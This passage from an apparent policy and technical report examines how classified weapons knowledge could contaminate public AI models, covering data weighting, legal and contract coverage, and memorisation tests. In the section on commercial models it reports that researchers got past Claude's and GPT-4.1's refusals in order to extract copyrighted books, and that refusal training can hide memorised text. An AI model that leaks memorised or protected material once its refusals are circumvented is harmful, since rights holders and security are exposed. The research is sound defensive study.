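Secrecy rules mainly cover facts, and most training techniques are the same whatever the subject. It is harder to decide whether a model's failures should be secret. Engineers need to know where a model fails in order to improve it, but a failure on a weapons problem may reveal that the published answer is wrong. The vendor has a commercial interest in knowing about these failures because its public model probably makes the same mistakes.

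### How a choice of data could pass on a secret

Suppose the vendor's public training data include 100 texts about ginger biscuits. Ninety give a baking time of ten or twelve minutes, and the other ten, all old trade manuals, give eleven. A model trained on them answers "eleven" about 10 per cent of the time.

At the bakery, the engineer watches bakers correct the chatbot week after week. She notices that its mistakes come from home cookbooks and that the trade manuals are usually more accurate. She doesn't remember any baking times, but back at the vendor she helps choose data for the next public model and has the training software count each trade manual nine times. The ten manuals now count as much as the 90 other texts, so the model answers "eleven" about half the time.

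She hasn't copied any documents or disclosed any numbers. The number eleven was already public, but she learned from the bakers' use of their model that the manuals were right, which wasn't public. This is a mild form of contamination that no test of the model's ancestry would find.

Test questions could have a similar effect. She might add some that can be answered correctly only by following the trade manuals. If her colleagues then train eight versions of the model and keep the one that scores best, their choice carries up to log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. They have never been to the bakery and don't know they are passing anything on.

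She might also try to protect the company by adding a filter rule that blocks questions about ginger biscuits and oven belt speed together. A competitor who found that the public chatbot would discuss either subject alone, but not both together, would learn that belt speed matters in making ginger biscuits.

### Knowledge that designers cannot write down

Some knowledge is never written down. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that this tacit knowledge is crucial to developing nuclear weapons. Explicit knowledge can be put into words, symbols or computer files, but people acquire tacit knowledge, like the ability to ride a bicycle, through practice and with help from someone who already has it.

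Part of the evidence comes from interviews, described in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, with nearly fifty current and retired members of the weapons laboratories. Designers said they depended on judgment, including a feel for which parts of a computer simulation to trust. One had tried to write everything down in a classified textbook and failed because the subject was "too dynamic". A newcomer with the right background in physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

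Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* reports that Livermore's early designers had access to all the explicit knowledge from Los Alamos, yet their first two nuclear tests failed.

Both kinds of evidence have weaknesses. MacKenzie concedes that some of the testimony was part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing, and that the designers had an interest in making their skill seem irreplaceable. Livermore's designers were trying unfamiliar materials and techniques, so inexperience may not fully explain the failures. Dennis concludes that a weapons programme without tacit knowledge would probably have more early failures, higher costs and longer delays, but would not stop.

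This research is mostly reassuring about AI engineers. An engineer who spends a year helping weapons scientists with a chatbot does not go through a designer's apprenticeship, so she could not take a designer's judgment back to her employer. But she could take back individual facts, which anyone can repeat without training. She would also develop a tacit sense of where the model goes wrong, which a classification reviewer can't inspect because she has never written it down.

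The models may be able to pick up some of the designers' judgment. MacKenzie called tacit knowledge a major barrier to putting human knowledge into artificially intelligent machines. But a language model learns from examples, without anyone stating the rules. A designer who corrects an answer applies judgment to one case, so an engineer who collects a thousand corrections may capture some judgment that a textbook writer could not.

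Dennis describes a comparable change in biology. PCR, a method for copying DNA, at first needed a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, but later laboratories could buy a machine to do it. It is unknown whether corrections could similarly make weapons judgment available without an expert, and they could not convey the manual skill of the machinists who make the parts.

### A weapons consultant who joined a company

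A dispute from the 1960s shows how hard it is to separate what people invent from what they remember. Keith Brueckner, a theoretical physicist, had consulted for Los Alamos in 1953 and knew how the hydrogen bomb worked. He later developed an idea for producing energy by laser fusion and took it to a private company, KMS Industries.

According to Scienceline's *The twisted tale of laser fusion* (2015), Brueckner told the government about the work in October 1969, and officials ordered him and the company's head to stop at once. The officials thought the idea was too close to the bomb and suspected Brueckner of profiting from what he had learned as a government contractor. When the two men persisted, officials threatened Brueckner with jail. The Atomic Energy Commission eventually let the company proceed.

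Brueckner denied that he had stolen the idea. In *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (Wellerstein, 2008), he said that the bomb had not been foremost in his mind during his early calculations, but he accepted that his knowledge of it had in some way affected his first designs. He was recalling events from almost forty years earlier, and Wellerstein notes that letters from the time contradict his memory that the commission treated him fairly. The idea could also have come from Livermore, which had been working on laser fusion in secret since 1960, apparently without Brueckner's knowledge.

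The government was able to intervene in 1969 because Brueckner told it what he was doing. The engineer who gave extra weight to trade manuals would have no reason to think she had anything to report.

### Secrecy agreements and need-to-know limits

People who receive a US security clearance sign an agreement not to disclose classified information. The duty lasts for life, and violating it can bring criminal penalties. Some must also submit books, articles and talks for government review before publication.

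These rules work best when people know they are disclosing something. They would deter a conscientious engineer from typing "eleven minutes" into a training file, but they would probably not affect her decision about the trade manuals, which she would regard as ordinary engineering. Even if she submitted her settings for review, the reviewer would find nothing to object to in the line "trade manuals: 9".

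Need-to-know limits work earlier, by keeping people away from material their job doesn't require. An engineer can repair a crashed server without reading anyone's prompts, but finding out why a model gives wrong answers usually requires reading them, unless a weapons scientist first turns the failure into a harmless example. The limits are therefore weakest for the staff who learn most about the model's failures.

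### Separate teams and waiting periods

A vendor could also restrict what engineers do after they return. Patent courts have considered a similar problem: a lawyer who sees a rival's confidential technology during a lawsuit may later write patent applications for his own client. In 2010 the Federal Circuit's *In re Deutsche Bank Trust Company Americas and Total Bank Solutions, LLC* set out how judges should handle this. The decision quotes an earlier court's view that it is "very difficult for the human mind to compartmentalize and selectively suppress information once learned", however good the person's intentions.

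An interim order in that case let the client's lead lawyer either avoid the confidential documents or read them and stay out of patent work on the same kind of financial service until a year after the lawsuit ended. The Federal Circuit held that judges should decide for each lawyer whether such a ban is needed. Lawyers who only file paperwork or assign staff pose little risk, while those who write patent applications or decide what the applications should cover pose much more. Judges must also weigh the harm to a client that loses its chosen lawyer.

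The same test would work for a vendor. An engineer who maintains servers could return directly to commercial work. One who chooses training data, writes tests or sets filter rules would have to avoid those tasks in subjects close to weapons, but she could still work on a model's speed or its ability in French.

How long a cleared engineer should stay away depends on what she knows. A year might be enough for knowledge of a model's failures, which goes out of date when a new base model makes different mistakes. No waiting period makes a weapons fact safe to use, and the secrecy agreement is the only safeguard that lasts for the rest of her life.

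The court's decision is better evidence that the danger exists than that a ban reduces it. The court explained why good intentions may not be enough, but it did not measure whether lawyers under such a ban use less of what they have read.

Experience with defence contractors has the same limitation. When a contractor's government work gives one division access to rivals' confidential information, the contractor may build a firewall around that division, with separate staff and files. Contracting officers can accept this as a remedy for some conflicts of interest, so firewalls are evidently practical, but that doesn't show they stop unconscious influence. A rival might discover that a file was copied, but would probably never notice that a manager bid slightly lower because of something he half remembered.

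### Clean-room methods

A clean room does not rely on anyone's ability to forget. Digital Law Online's *New Software from Old* explains how software companies use one to imitate a program without copying its code. One team studies the original and writes a specification of what it does. A lawyer checks that the specification contains none of the protected code. A second team, which has never seen the original, writes a new program from the specification alone. Companies used this method to build computers compatible with IBM's personal computer.

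The method also protects against unconscious copying, which can still infringe copyright. A court found that George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" infringed the copyright of "He's So Fine", a song he had heard years before writing it.

An employee of the software company Altai put about 30 per cent of the code from a former employer's program into one of Altai's products. Altai's managers learned of it only when the former employer sued, about three years later. Altai then used a limited clean room, excluding the employee and having other programmers rewrite the copied parts. The courts found that the old version infringed copyright and the new one did not.

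An AI vendor could organise its work in the same way. A cleared team inside the laboratory would describe the improvement a model needs, for example, "Write 5,000 problems in which two temperatures change at once, set in kitchens." A classification reviewer would check the description, and a team without clearances would write the problems from public sources. The cleared team could then test the new model inside the laboratory and report only whether it had improved, much as NNSA returned labels to Anthropic.

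The analogy has a serious limit because copyright protects a program's code but not its function. A specification may therefore describe everything the program does without infringing copyright. Restricted Data covers information in any wording, so an accurate specification can itself be a leak. A copyright lawyer would approve "Make the model answer eleven", but a classification reviewer would have to remove the fact as well as the wording, and ask whether the choice of kitchen problems revealed anything about the laboratory's work.

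Even so, Altai's experience is the best evidence here that a personnel barrier can work, because the company removed the knowledgeable employee from the work instead of asking him to ignore what he knew, and a court accepted the result. But a court can compare two programs line by line, and nobody could compare an engineer's memory with a model's weights that way.

### The cost of keeping experts apart

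A vendor could object that separation defeats the purpose of sending experts. The history of tacit knowledge supports the objection. Dennis describes how physicists in the 1930s struggled to build cyclotrons, early machines for smashing atoms, from published papers. To build one in Washington, Merle Tuve brought in a graduate of the Berkeley group that had invented the cyclotron. Weapons laboratories want a vendor's engineers for the same reason, since manuals don't contain everything the engineers know about training models. The vendor wants them back with what they have learned, and OpenAI says its cleared researchers will help improve its systems.

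The usual reply is that most training techniques are unclassified. Engineers can learn how many passes to make over a set of documents, or how to recover from a crash, by training on harmless text. The laboratories' federated project compared its training methods on public scientific papers. An engineer who confirms a method this way can use it anywhere, and the vendor loses little by keeping her away from the laboratory's archive.

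The reply mostly holds for technique, but some findings about training also reveal something about the archive, such as "tables of test results taught the model more than the written reports did." The reply also doesn't cover the model's failures, which are the most useful information for the vendor and which engineers can't always reproduce with harmless text.

Restricting particular tasks would therefore be less of a burden than barring every returning engineer from commercial work. The burden would fall mainly on the few people who choose data and write tests for physics and materials science. The weapons laboratories would also want these people's help most. The Federal Circuit recognised the same conflict with lawyers when it observed that what makes a lawyer valuable to a client often makes him risky too.

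## What do law and contracts forbid, and what do they leave open?

A vendor that keeps its cleared engineers away from commercial work is partly obeying the law and partly going beyond it. US law punishes people who disclose Restricted Data, but most of the offences depend on what the person knew. Newer procurement rules directly address training AI on government data, but they don't cover classified nuclear work.

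### Disclosure offences and what they require

The Atomic Energy Act's main offence covers documents, sketches, instruments, notes and "information involving or incorporating Restricted Data". The list also includes "model", by which Congress meant a physical model, but a file of AI model weights that holds a classified fact would probably count as information. The table compares the Act's disclosure offences with two related provisions.

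| Provision | Whom it covers | What the government must show | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, section 224(a) | Anyone who has Restricted Data | Disclosure with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Life in prison |
| Atomic Energy Act, section 224(b) | Anyone who has Restricted Data | Disclosure with reason to believe that someone will use the data in either way | Ten years |
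| Atomic Energy Act, section 227 | Present and former government employees, contractors and contractors' staff | Knowing disclosure to an unauthorised person, with at least reason to believe that the data are restricted and the person unauthorised | A $12,500 fine |
| Espionage Act, 18 U.S.C. § 793(f) | Anyone entrusted with national defence information | Gross negligence that lets the information leave its proper place | Ten years |
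| Atomic Energy Act, section 234B | Department of Energy contractors and subcontractors | A breach of the department's security rules | A civil penalty of $100,000 per breach, before inflation |

Publishing a model could count as disclosure. In the case against *The Progressive*, the judge accepted that publishing a magazine article would "communicate" its contents under section 224. The Act also lets the government ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens, as it did in that case, but only if officials know a release is coming.

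Suppose the law protected the ginger biscuit recipe as it protects Restricted Data. The vendor publishes a model that outputs "eleven minutes" because an engineer started its training from the wrong checkpoint, and nobody at the company has noticed. Section 224 would not apply, because nobody intended harm or had reason to expect it, and neither would Section 227, because nobody knowingly communicated the recipe. Unwittingly releasing a contaminated model is therefore probably not a crime under the Atomic Energy Act, although no court has considered such a case.

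The answer is less clear if someone had a warning. A release manager might see that the model's lineage has a gap that leads back to a classified network, and publish the model anyway. A prosecutor could argue that she had reason to believe it contained Restricted Data. She could reply that doubts about a model's history are not reason to believe it contains Restricted Data, and that she didn't knowingly communicate any.

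Knowledge may also be split between teams. The cleared engineers might know that a checkpoint came from the laboratory, while the release team knows only that it is about to publish that checkpoint. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to combine what a company's employees knew. Other courts have been reluctant to combine innocent pieces of knowledge into a guilty state of mind. Separate teams protect against contamination, but they could also make it harder to prove that a company knew about any contamination that occurred.

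The Espionage Act's gross negligence standard better fits the accidents described earlier. An engineer who copied a folder out of a classified system and left it where it would be collected to train a public model might have committed an offence under the Act without meaning to release anything. But ordinary carelessness is not enough, and prosecutors have very rarely charged anyone with gross negligence.

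Civil penalties don't require intent. In 2006 a subcontractor's employee took classified pages and a memory stick home from Los Alamos. The following year the Department of Energy proposed to fine the University of California, which had run the laboratory, $3 million. A vendor working for a weapons laboratory could likewise be fined for an honest mistake by its staff. The threat of a fine gives contractors a reason to prevent leaks through files, but the department can act only on breaches it discovers.

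### Rules for people with clearances

The Department of Energy's rule on classification review, 10 CFR part 1045, provides for penalties when someone misclassifies information, whether negligently or deliberately. However, its duties fall mainly on agencies and people with authorised access to Restricted Data, so a vendor's uncleared release team could publish a contaminated model with no duty under the rule to submit it for review first.

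Companies with security clearances must also follow 32 CFR part 117, the government's rulebook for protecting classified information in industry. They may process such information only on authorised systems and must report any loss or suspected compromise. Contractors at the weapons laboratories mainly follow the Department of Energy's security orders, which impose similar duties.

Under part 117, a contractor may not publicly disclose even unclassified information about a classified contract without the review that the contract specifies. This rule would probably stop an engineer from publishing a paper on where a classified model fails. It is less likely to stop her from using the same knowledge to choose training data inside the company, because that is not a public disclosure.

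### OMB memorandum M-25-22

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-22 on buying AI. It requires agencies' contracts to permanently prohibit vendors from using non-public agency inputs or the resulting outputs to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent.

The memorandum's wording fits distillation well, because a student model trains on another model's outputs, but it fits a reused checkpoint less well. A vendor paid to fine-tune a private copy of a model on an agency's documents is not training a publicly available model. If the vendor later builds a public model from that copy, it uses the weights instead of inputs or outputs. The agency could argue that this indirectly uses its data, but the memorandum does not mention weights.

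The memorandum exempts intelligence agencies, some common commercial products, and AI that is part of a national security system. Under federal law, national security systems include those that protect information kept classified under an Act of Congress. Any network approved for Restricted Data meets that definition, so the memorandum's training ban does not apply to the classified models at the weapons laboratories.

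### The GSA clause of June 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts that other agencies can use, tried to turn the same policy into detailed contract terms. Its *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) opened draft clause 552.239-7001 for comment on June 17.

The draft defined government data as everything that went into a language model for the government and everything that came out. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) reproduces the definitions. Inputs included prompts, documents, knowledge bases and account information, while outputs included answers, corrections, logs, metadata, anonymised data and synthetic data. Technical records, such as token counts and processing times, fell outside the definition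 only if they revealed neither government information nor the context of its use.

Contractors could not use any of this to train, fine-tune or otherwise improve a model for other customers. They also could not use it to inform their own strategy or operations (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). That restriction could cover what a company learns from a contract as well as the files it keeps. Under the draft, contractors could not use feedback to improve a system if the feedback included government data, and they had to reserve customised models for the government.

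The draft also required content-blind handling, which Letson and colleagues call "eyes off". Software would process the data while encryption and access controls kept the contractor's staff from reading it, and audit logs would record what the system did without copying the text. This would protect against leaks from engineers' memories as well as from copied files, because the engineers would never see the prompts.

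Because one company may sell a service that runs on another's model, the draft extended these duties along the supply chain, with separate clauses for developers, operators, integrators and service providers. It required the main contractor to vet each of them, obtain contract terms or signed assurances, and report any known breach within 72 hours.

At the end of the work, the contractor had to delete the government's data and certify the deletion in writing. Such a certificate would be weak evidence that a trained model had not retained the data. If the vendor had fine-tuned a public model on the biscuit company's recipe in breach of the contract, its staff could delete every copy of the recipe and truthfully certify the deletion, while the model could still output "eleven minutes".

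### What industry objected to

The software industry group BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, raised the same problem in *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026), objecting that companies cannot isolate or remove particular data once a model has trained on them. BSA offered this as a reason to relax the requirements, but it is also a strong reason to prevent such training.

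The sharpest disagreement was over feedback. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wanted GSA to delete the provision, or at least to let companies improve their models with combined feedback that doesn't identify the customer. It argued that commercial licences universally allow this and that a ban could prevent a company from fixing a fault for everyone. BSA went further and asked GSA to let companies use inputs and outputs to improve their services if this either benefited only the government or neither identified it nor revealed its confidential information.

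That may be a reasonable compromise for ordinary government work, but it would be a poor safeguard for weapons information, because removing names does not remove a secret. "Ginger biscuits bake for eleven minutes" could reveal part of a secret recipe without identifying the company or any of its bakers. A vendor also can't remove confidential information it doesn't recognise, and its staff may not know which answers are secret.

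Other objections concerned what a contractor can control. Sensitive text that users type may end up in technical logs, and BSA warned that logs can mix several customers' records, which makes them hard to delete on demand. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement noted that a firm reselling another company's model usually can't stop the developer from reviewing content. PSC (2026), another contractors' association, called the supply-chain duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models because they may have no contract with anyone who uses their models. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies concerned about excluding open-source AI.

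BSA also described a "hidden lineage" in commercial AI. Routine fine-tuning and distillation can obscure which models a product derives from, and documentation often omits them. BSA was objecting to limits on foreign components, but a vendor that can't tell whether a product derives from a foreign model might also be unable to tell whether it derives from a classified one.

### The clause now in force

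GSA issued a final clause on September 28, 2026, and it took effect on October 19. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and then adopted the clause as a "class deviation". A class deviation is a policy that applies until GSA withdraws it or makes it permanent through formal rulemaking.

MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that contractors still may not use government data to train or improve models unless the contract expressly authorises it. The exception is necessary because an agency may want a model trained on its own documents. But once training is authorised, the protection depends on whether the contract also limits where the trained weights can go. Contractors must still keep government data separate from other customers' data and delete the government data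 when the contract ends, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise.

Several changes narrow the clause. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that it now applies only if a language model is a material feature of the system the government is buying and government data go directly into the model or come out of it. Contractors' internal tools are generally exempt. A subcontractor now has supply-chain duties if it stores, trains on or otherwise handles government data while working on the AI system.

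Metadata and logs no longer count as outputs. For contamination, this matters more for ratings and usage patterns than for logs that quote a user's prompt, because the prompt is still an input. GSA seems to have recognised this risk by adding a definition of "Government Usage Context". The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the term covers records of the government's use that, singly or together, reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its non-public activities. A record of a sudden rise in questions from one warhead team would fit that description, if the clause applied to a weapons laboratory's network.

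The final text also lets contractors keep their rights in "general capability gains" that do not contain, derive from or reveal government data. This provision concerns intellectual property and does not itself permit training, but the same test would help decide what an engineer may take back to her employer. A better way to restart a crashed training run is plainly a general gain. A decision to count trade manuals nine times is harder to classify, because it derives from bakers' corrections but contains none of them.

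### Why the clause does not reach classified nuclear work

The GSA clause applies to purchases through GSA, whereas the weapons laboratories work under Department of Energy contracts. Nothing in the published accounts indicates that the clause covers classified systems. It also relies on FedRAMP, a programme that authorises cloud services for unclassified government information, which suggests that GSA did not design the clause for Restricted Data.

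The clause could still protect against one kind of accident. If a laboratory bought an unclassified chatbot under a GSA contract and an employee typed a classified fact into it, that would still be a classified spill. But the prompt would be government data, so the vendor would not be allowed to train on it, which could otherwise carry the fact into a public model.

Classified work still has some protection without a GSA clause. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) says that other contract terms on safeguarding government information continue to apply where the new clause does not. For classified work, these include the security rules for cleared contractors. Those rules are stricter than the GSA clause about who may see a document or where a file may go, but officials wrote them with disclosure in mind, so they lack an explicit ban on training like GSA's.

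### The released Pentagon agreements

The released versions of the Pentagon's agreements with AI companies don't show such a ban, though the agreements themselves might contain one. Biddle describes an information-sharing provision under which the companies promise to give feedback on the department's AI plans and to brief it on model performance. In return, they may receive test data sets and mission briefings.

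Passing secrets to a cleared employee under such an agreement is not an unlawful disclosure, because she is authorised to receive them. But the agreement cannot make it lawful to pass Restricted Data on to the public. Short of disclosing it, the employee may use what she has learned to plan tests or choose data for a commercial product. A contract could prohibit that, but the visible passages do not show whether these contracts do.

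The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a version of OpenAI's contract, labelled P00003, under which the company was to test, evaluate and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". The contract defines these as models designed for national security use with "minimal refusal rates". Refinement could mean further training, which would make each mission model a separate branch of the commercial model it was based on. The released text doesn't specify whether the training data would be classified or whether OpenAI could use any of the resulting weights in its other products.

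The final text of the agreement is in dispute. A separate document, signed on February 6, 2026, shows that OpenAI accepted an expanded version P00003. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the released text was the signed contract. Hours later, after reporters contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation, and within days said that the released text was not the final version. OpenAI says that it was an earlier draft and that the company had rejected the phrase about refusals. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in none of its active contracts with OpenAI.

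The dispute is about refusals, not mission models as a whole. The February 27 version, which allowed OpenAI's models onto classified networks, has the same heading about testing and refining mission models. But the government redacted all the text under that heading, along with the section on oversight. Biddle adds that the government withheld descriptions of other new deliverables to protect military secrets and confidential company information. The public therefore can't read the passages most likely to control a derivative model's weights, logs and later use.

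### Terms at the Department of Energy

No published Department of Energy terms appear to deal specifically with models derived from classified data. The department's standard security clause requires contractors to protect classified information and to return or dispose of it at the end of a contract, unless the department lets them keep it. Together, this clause and the classification rule's broad definition of classified matter should prevent a vendor from keeping the weights of such a model.

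The three laboratories needed a memorandum on transferring weights even among themselves, which shows that general rules were not enough. A contract with a vendor would need to go further. It could list every kind of file that training produces, including checkpoints, adapters, gradients, optimiser states and reward models, and forbid the vendor to use any of them in another product. It could also specify which lessons engineers may take away and who must approve them.

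### Coverage of the six routes

Without such terms, much depends on whether an object counts as data. The case for protecting weights is strongest, because people can often extract facts from them. A vendor could argue that a derivative's weights reveal nothing if no known method can extract any secret from them. The laboratory could answer that the weights still contain what the model learned.

A gradient, or an update averaged over millions of tokens, is a more doubtful case. GSA's June draft included "derivative data" among a model's outputs, but it referred to things the language model itself produces, and training software produces gradients. A rating without its prompt is also a doubtful case, because it carries almost no information until someone attaches it to an answer.

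Neither the memorandum nor the GSA clause applies to classified nuclear work. The table treats them as if they applied to a weapons laboratory, to show what their wording would cover. The Pentagon column includes only the text the government has released.

| Route | Secrecy law and security rules | M-25-22 wording | GSA clause wording | Pentagon agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Covered if an output reveals a secret; arguable for hidden signals | Covered | Covered | No ban visible |
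| Synthetic data and tests | Covered if a page reveals a secret, even indirectly | Covered unless the agency consents | Covered unless the contract authorises training | Companies may receive test data sets |
| Logged feedback | Covered for classified prompts and corrections; arguable for ratings | Covered for prompts and answers; arguable for ratings | Covered for prompts and answers; arguable for ratings and usage records | Oversight terms redacted |
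| Reused checkpoint | Covered if secrets are recoverable; otherwise arguable | Arguable, because it does not mention weights | Probably covered for a model customised for the government | Terms on refining models redacted |
| Merged adapter | Covered if secrets are recoverable; arguable for gradients and averaged updates | Arguable | Probably covered for a customised adapter; arguable for gradients | Terms on refining models redacted |
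| Engineers' memories | Covered for secret facts; arguable for a model's failures; not covered for general technique | Not covered unless someone writes the data down | Arguable for lessons drawn from government data; not covered for general technique | Briefings allowed; no limit on later use visible |

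## Which tests show that a public model has memorised a given text?

A training ban is hard to enforce unless somebody can show what a model contains, and neither a deletion certificate nor an ancestry test shows this. A tester who holds the text can test the model directly by checking whether it can reproduce the text or by estimating whether the text was in its training data. Researchers developed both tests mainly for copyright and privacy questions, where the tester can usually enter the text into any model, but a weapons laboratory cannot do that with classified documents.

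### Continuing a text word for word

An extraction test gives the model the first part of a passage (the prefix) and checks whether it produces the next part (the suffix) exactly, as Borkar and colleagues did with 50 tokens of each. Models normally choose each token at random according to its probability, so a single attempt can fail by bad luck. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) therefore measures how likely the model is to succeed. If *q*ₜ is the probability that the model gives to token *t* of the suffix after reading everything before it, the probability of extraction is

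*p* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*₅₀.

Someone with the weights can compute *p* in one pass, without generating any text. The product shrinks quickly, as the table shows for a suffix whose tokens are all equally probable.

| Probability of each token | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 87% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.1% | about one in a quadrillion |

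A model that has never seen a passage will usually assign low probabilities to several of its words, so even a 0.1 per cent probability of producing a given 50-token suffix is remarkably high. At that probability, about 3,000 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of producing the suffix at least once.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues applied this measure to 200 books and 14 downloadable models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and counted a suffix as extracted if *p* was at least 0.1 per cent. Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. For that model, suffixes with a *p* of at least 1 per cent covered 91 per cent of the Harry Potter book,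 but 0.4 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel from the same training collection. Suffixes with a *p* of at least 50 per cent covered 43 per cent of the Harry Potter book. The researchers also got the model to regenerate nearly all of that book from its first few words.

The same model had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of random passages from that collection. A laboratory that tested a random sample of its archive could therefore miss a few reports that a public model can reproduce almost completely. The laboratory should also test long prefixes, because Cooper and colleagues extracted more text as they lengthened the prefix from 25 to 800 tokens.

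### How high a probability has to be

Some passages are easy to complete without having seen them. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens with OLMo 2, a model whose training data are public. The test used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 from articles dated after the training data ended. The 32-billion-parameter version correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.5 per cent of the passages it had trained on and 1.8 per cent of those it had not, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could have been good guessing. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent.

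They recommend setting the threshold with a matched comparison, which means running exactly the same test on similar text that the model cannot have trained on. If *k* of *N* such passages score at least as high as the suspect passage, the p-value is

(*k* + 1) / (*N* + 1).

If none of 999 comparison passages scores as high as the tested text, the p-value is one in 1,000. The comparison also shows when a test would succeed with any text. One published method searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence. It worked on Llama 2 with a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also with a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

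*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) suggests using books published after a model's training date for such comparisons. A weapons laboratory could use classified reports kept out of the derivative's training data, provided they were similar in subject and format. It would have to check them for passages copied from other texts. When Cooper and colleagues compared *The Hunger Games* with a recent novel, they had to remove the novel's quotations from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was probably in the model's training data.

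Using matched books as the standard gave probability thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B of between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, far below the 0.1 per cent of the earlier study. By these thresholds, the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 per cent of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. A tester with the weights could therefore find memorised passages that an ordinary user would never see. Those passages may still matter to a security officer, because better ways of generating text can recover some improbable passages with about as much computation as 20 attempts.

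A model that fails to reproduce a passage from one prefix may still have memorised it, since another prefix might bring it out. A laboratory can therefore use extraction to show that a model has memorised a document, but not to rule out memorisation.

### Commercial models that refuse

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They could send prompts and read replies but had no access to token probabilities. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue the text exactly, and then kept asking for more. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, to exclude coincidental matches.

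Given the plain request, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8 per cent of the Harry Potter book and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused. After the researchers got past the refusals, Claude reproduced 95.8 per cent of the book, while GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0 per cent and stopped after the first chapter. Each figure comes from the most successful run, and the settings differed for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the models. Most attempts with other books recovered no more than 10 per cent.

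The Claude result shows that refusal training can hide text that a model has almost completely memorised. This matters particularly for weapons information because vendors train models to refuse dangerous nuclear questions and add filters that block the answers. A contaminated model and a clean one might both refuse, so a tester who sees only replies could not tell them apart. A tester with the weights can compute the probability of the text even if the model refuses to write it.

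### Membership inference

Training on a passage can make a model assign it a slightly higher probability without enabling the model to recite it. Membership inference is a statistical test for that increase. The tester scores the passage and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. A common score, taken from the training-order test, is the log of the ratio between the suspect model's probability for the passage and a reference model's, divided by the number of tokens. The reference model must never have been trained on the passage.

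The test's true-positive rate is the share of training passages it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of other passages it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a passage raises both rates. Researchers often summarise performance at all thresholds as the AUC, the chance that a random training passage scores higher than a random passage from outside the training data.

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tests LiRA, one of the most powerful methods. LiRA uses many reference models, some trained on the passage and some not, and checks which group the suspect model more closely resembles. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models for this, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Under typical training conditions, with one pass over the data, the AUC stayed below 0.7.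 Ten passes raised it from 0.57 to 0.80 for one model, which suggests that documents would be easier to detect if a derivative model had been trained on them repeatedly.

Membership inference and extraction tests can also give different results. Of the 1,000 passages with the highest scores on LiRA, a membership inference test, 713 were in the training data, but the easiest of these to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

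Later results are no more encouraging. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on the OLMo 2 models, and the best had an average AUC of 0.68. When the training passages and the comparison passages differed in other ways, the AUC of some methods changed by as much as 0.42. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on some earlier benchmarks, such differences made the two groups of text so easy to tell apart that methods that did not use the model at all did far better than the published tests.

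Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing at random which documents to add to the training data (*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, 2026). They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and tossed a coin to choose one from each pair. They then repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for the smallest OLMo 2 model with the chosen documents inserted. The official model, which was trained on the same data in the same order but without the insertions, served as the reference.

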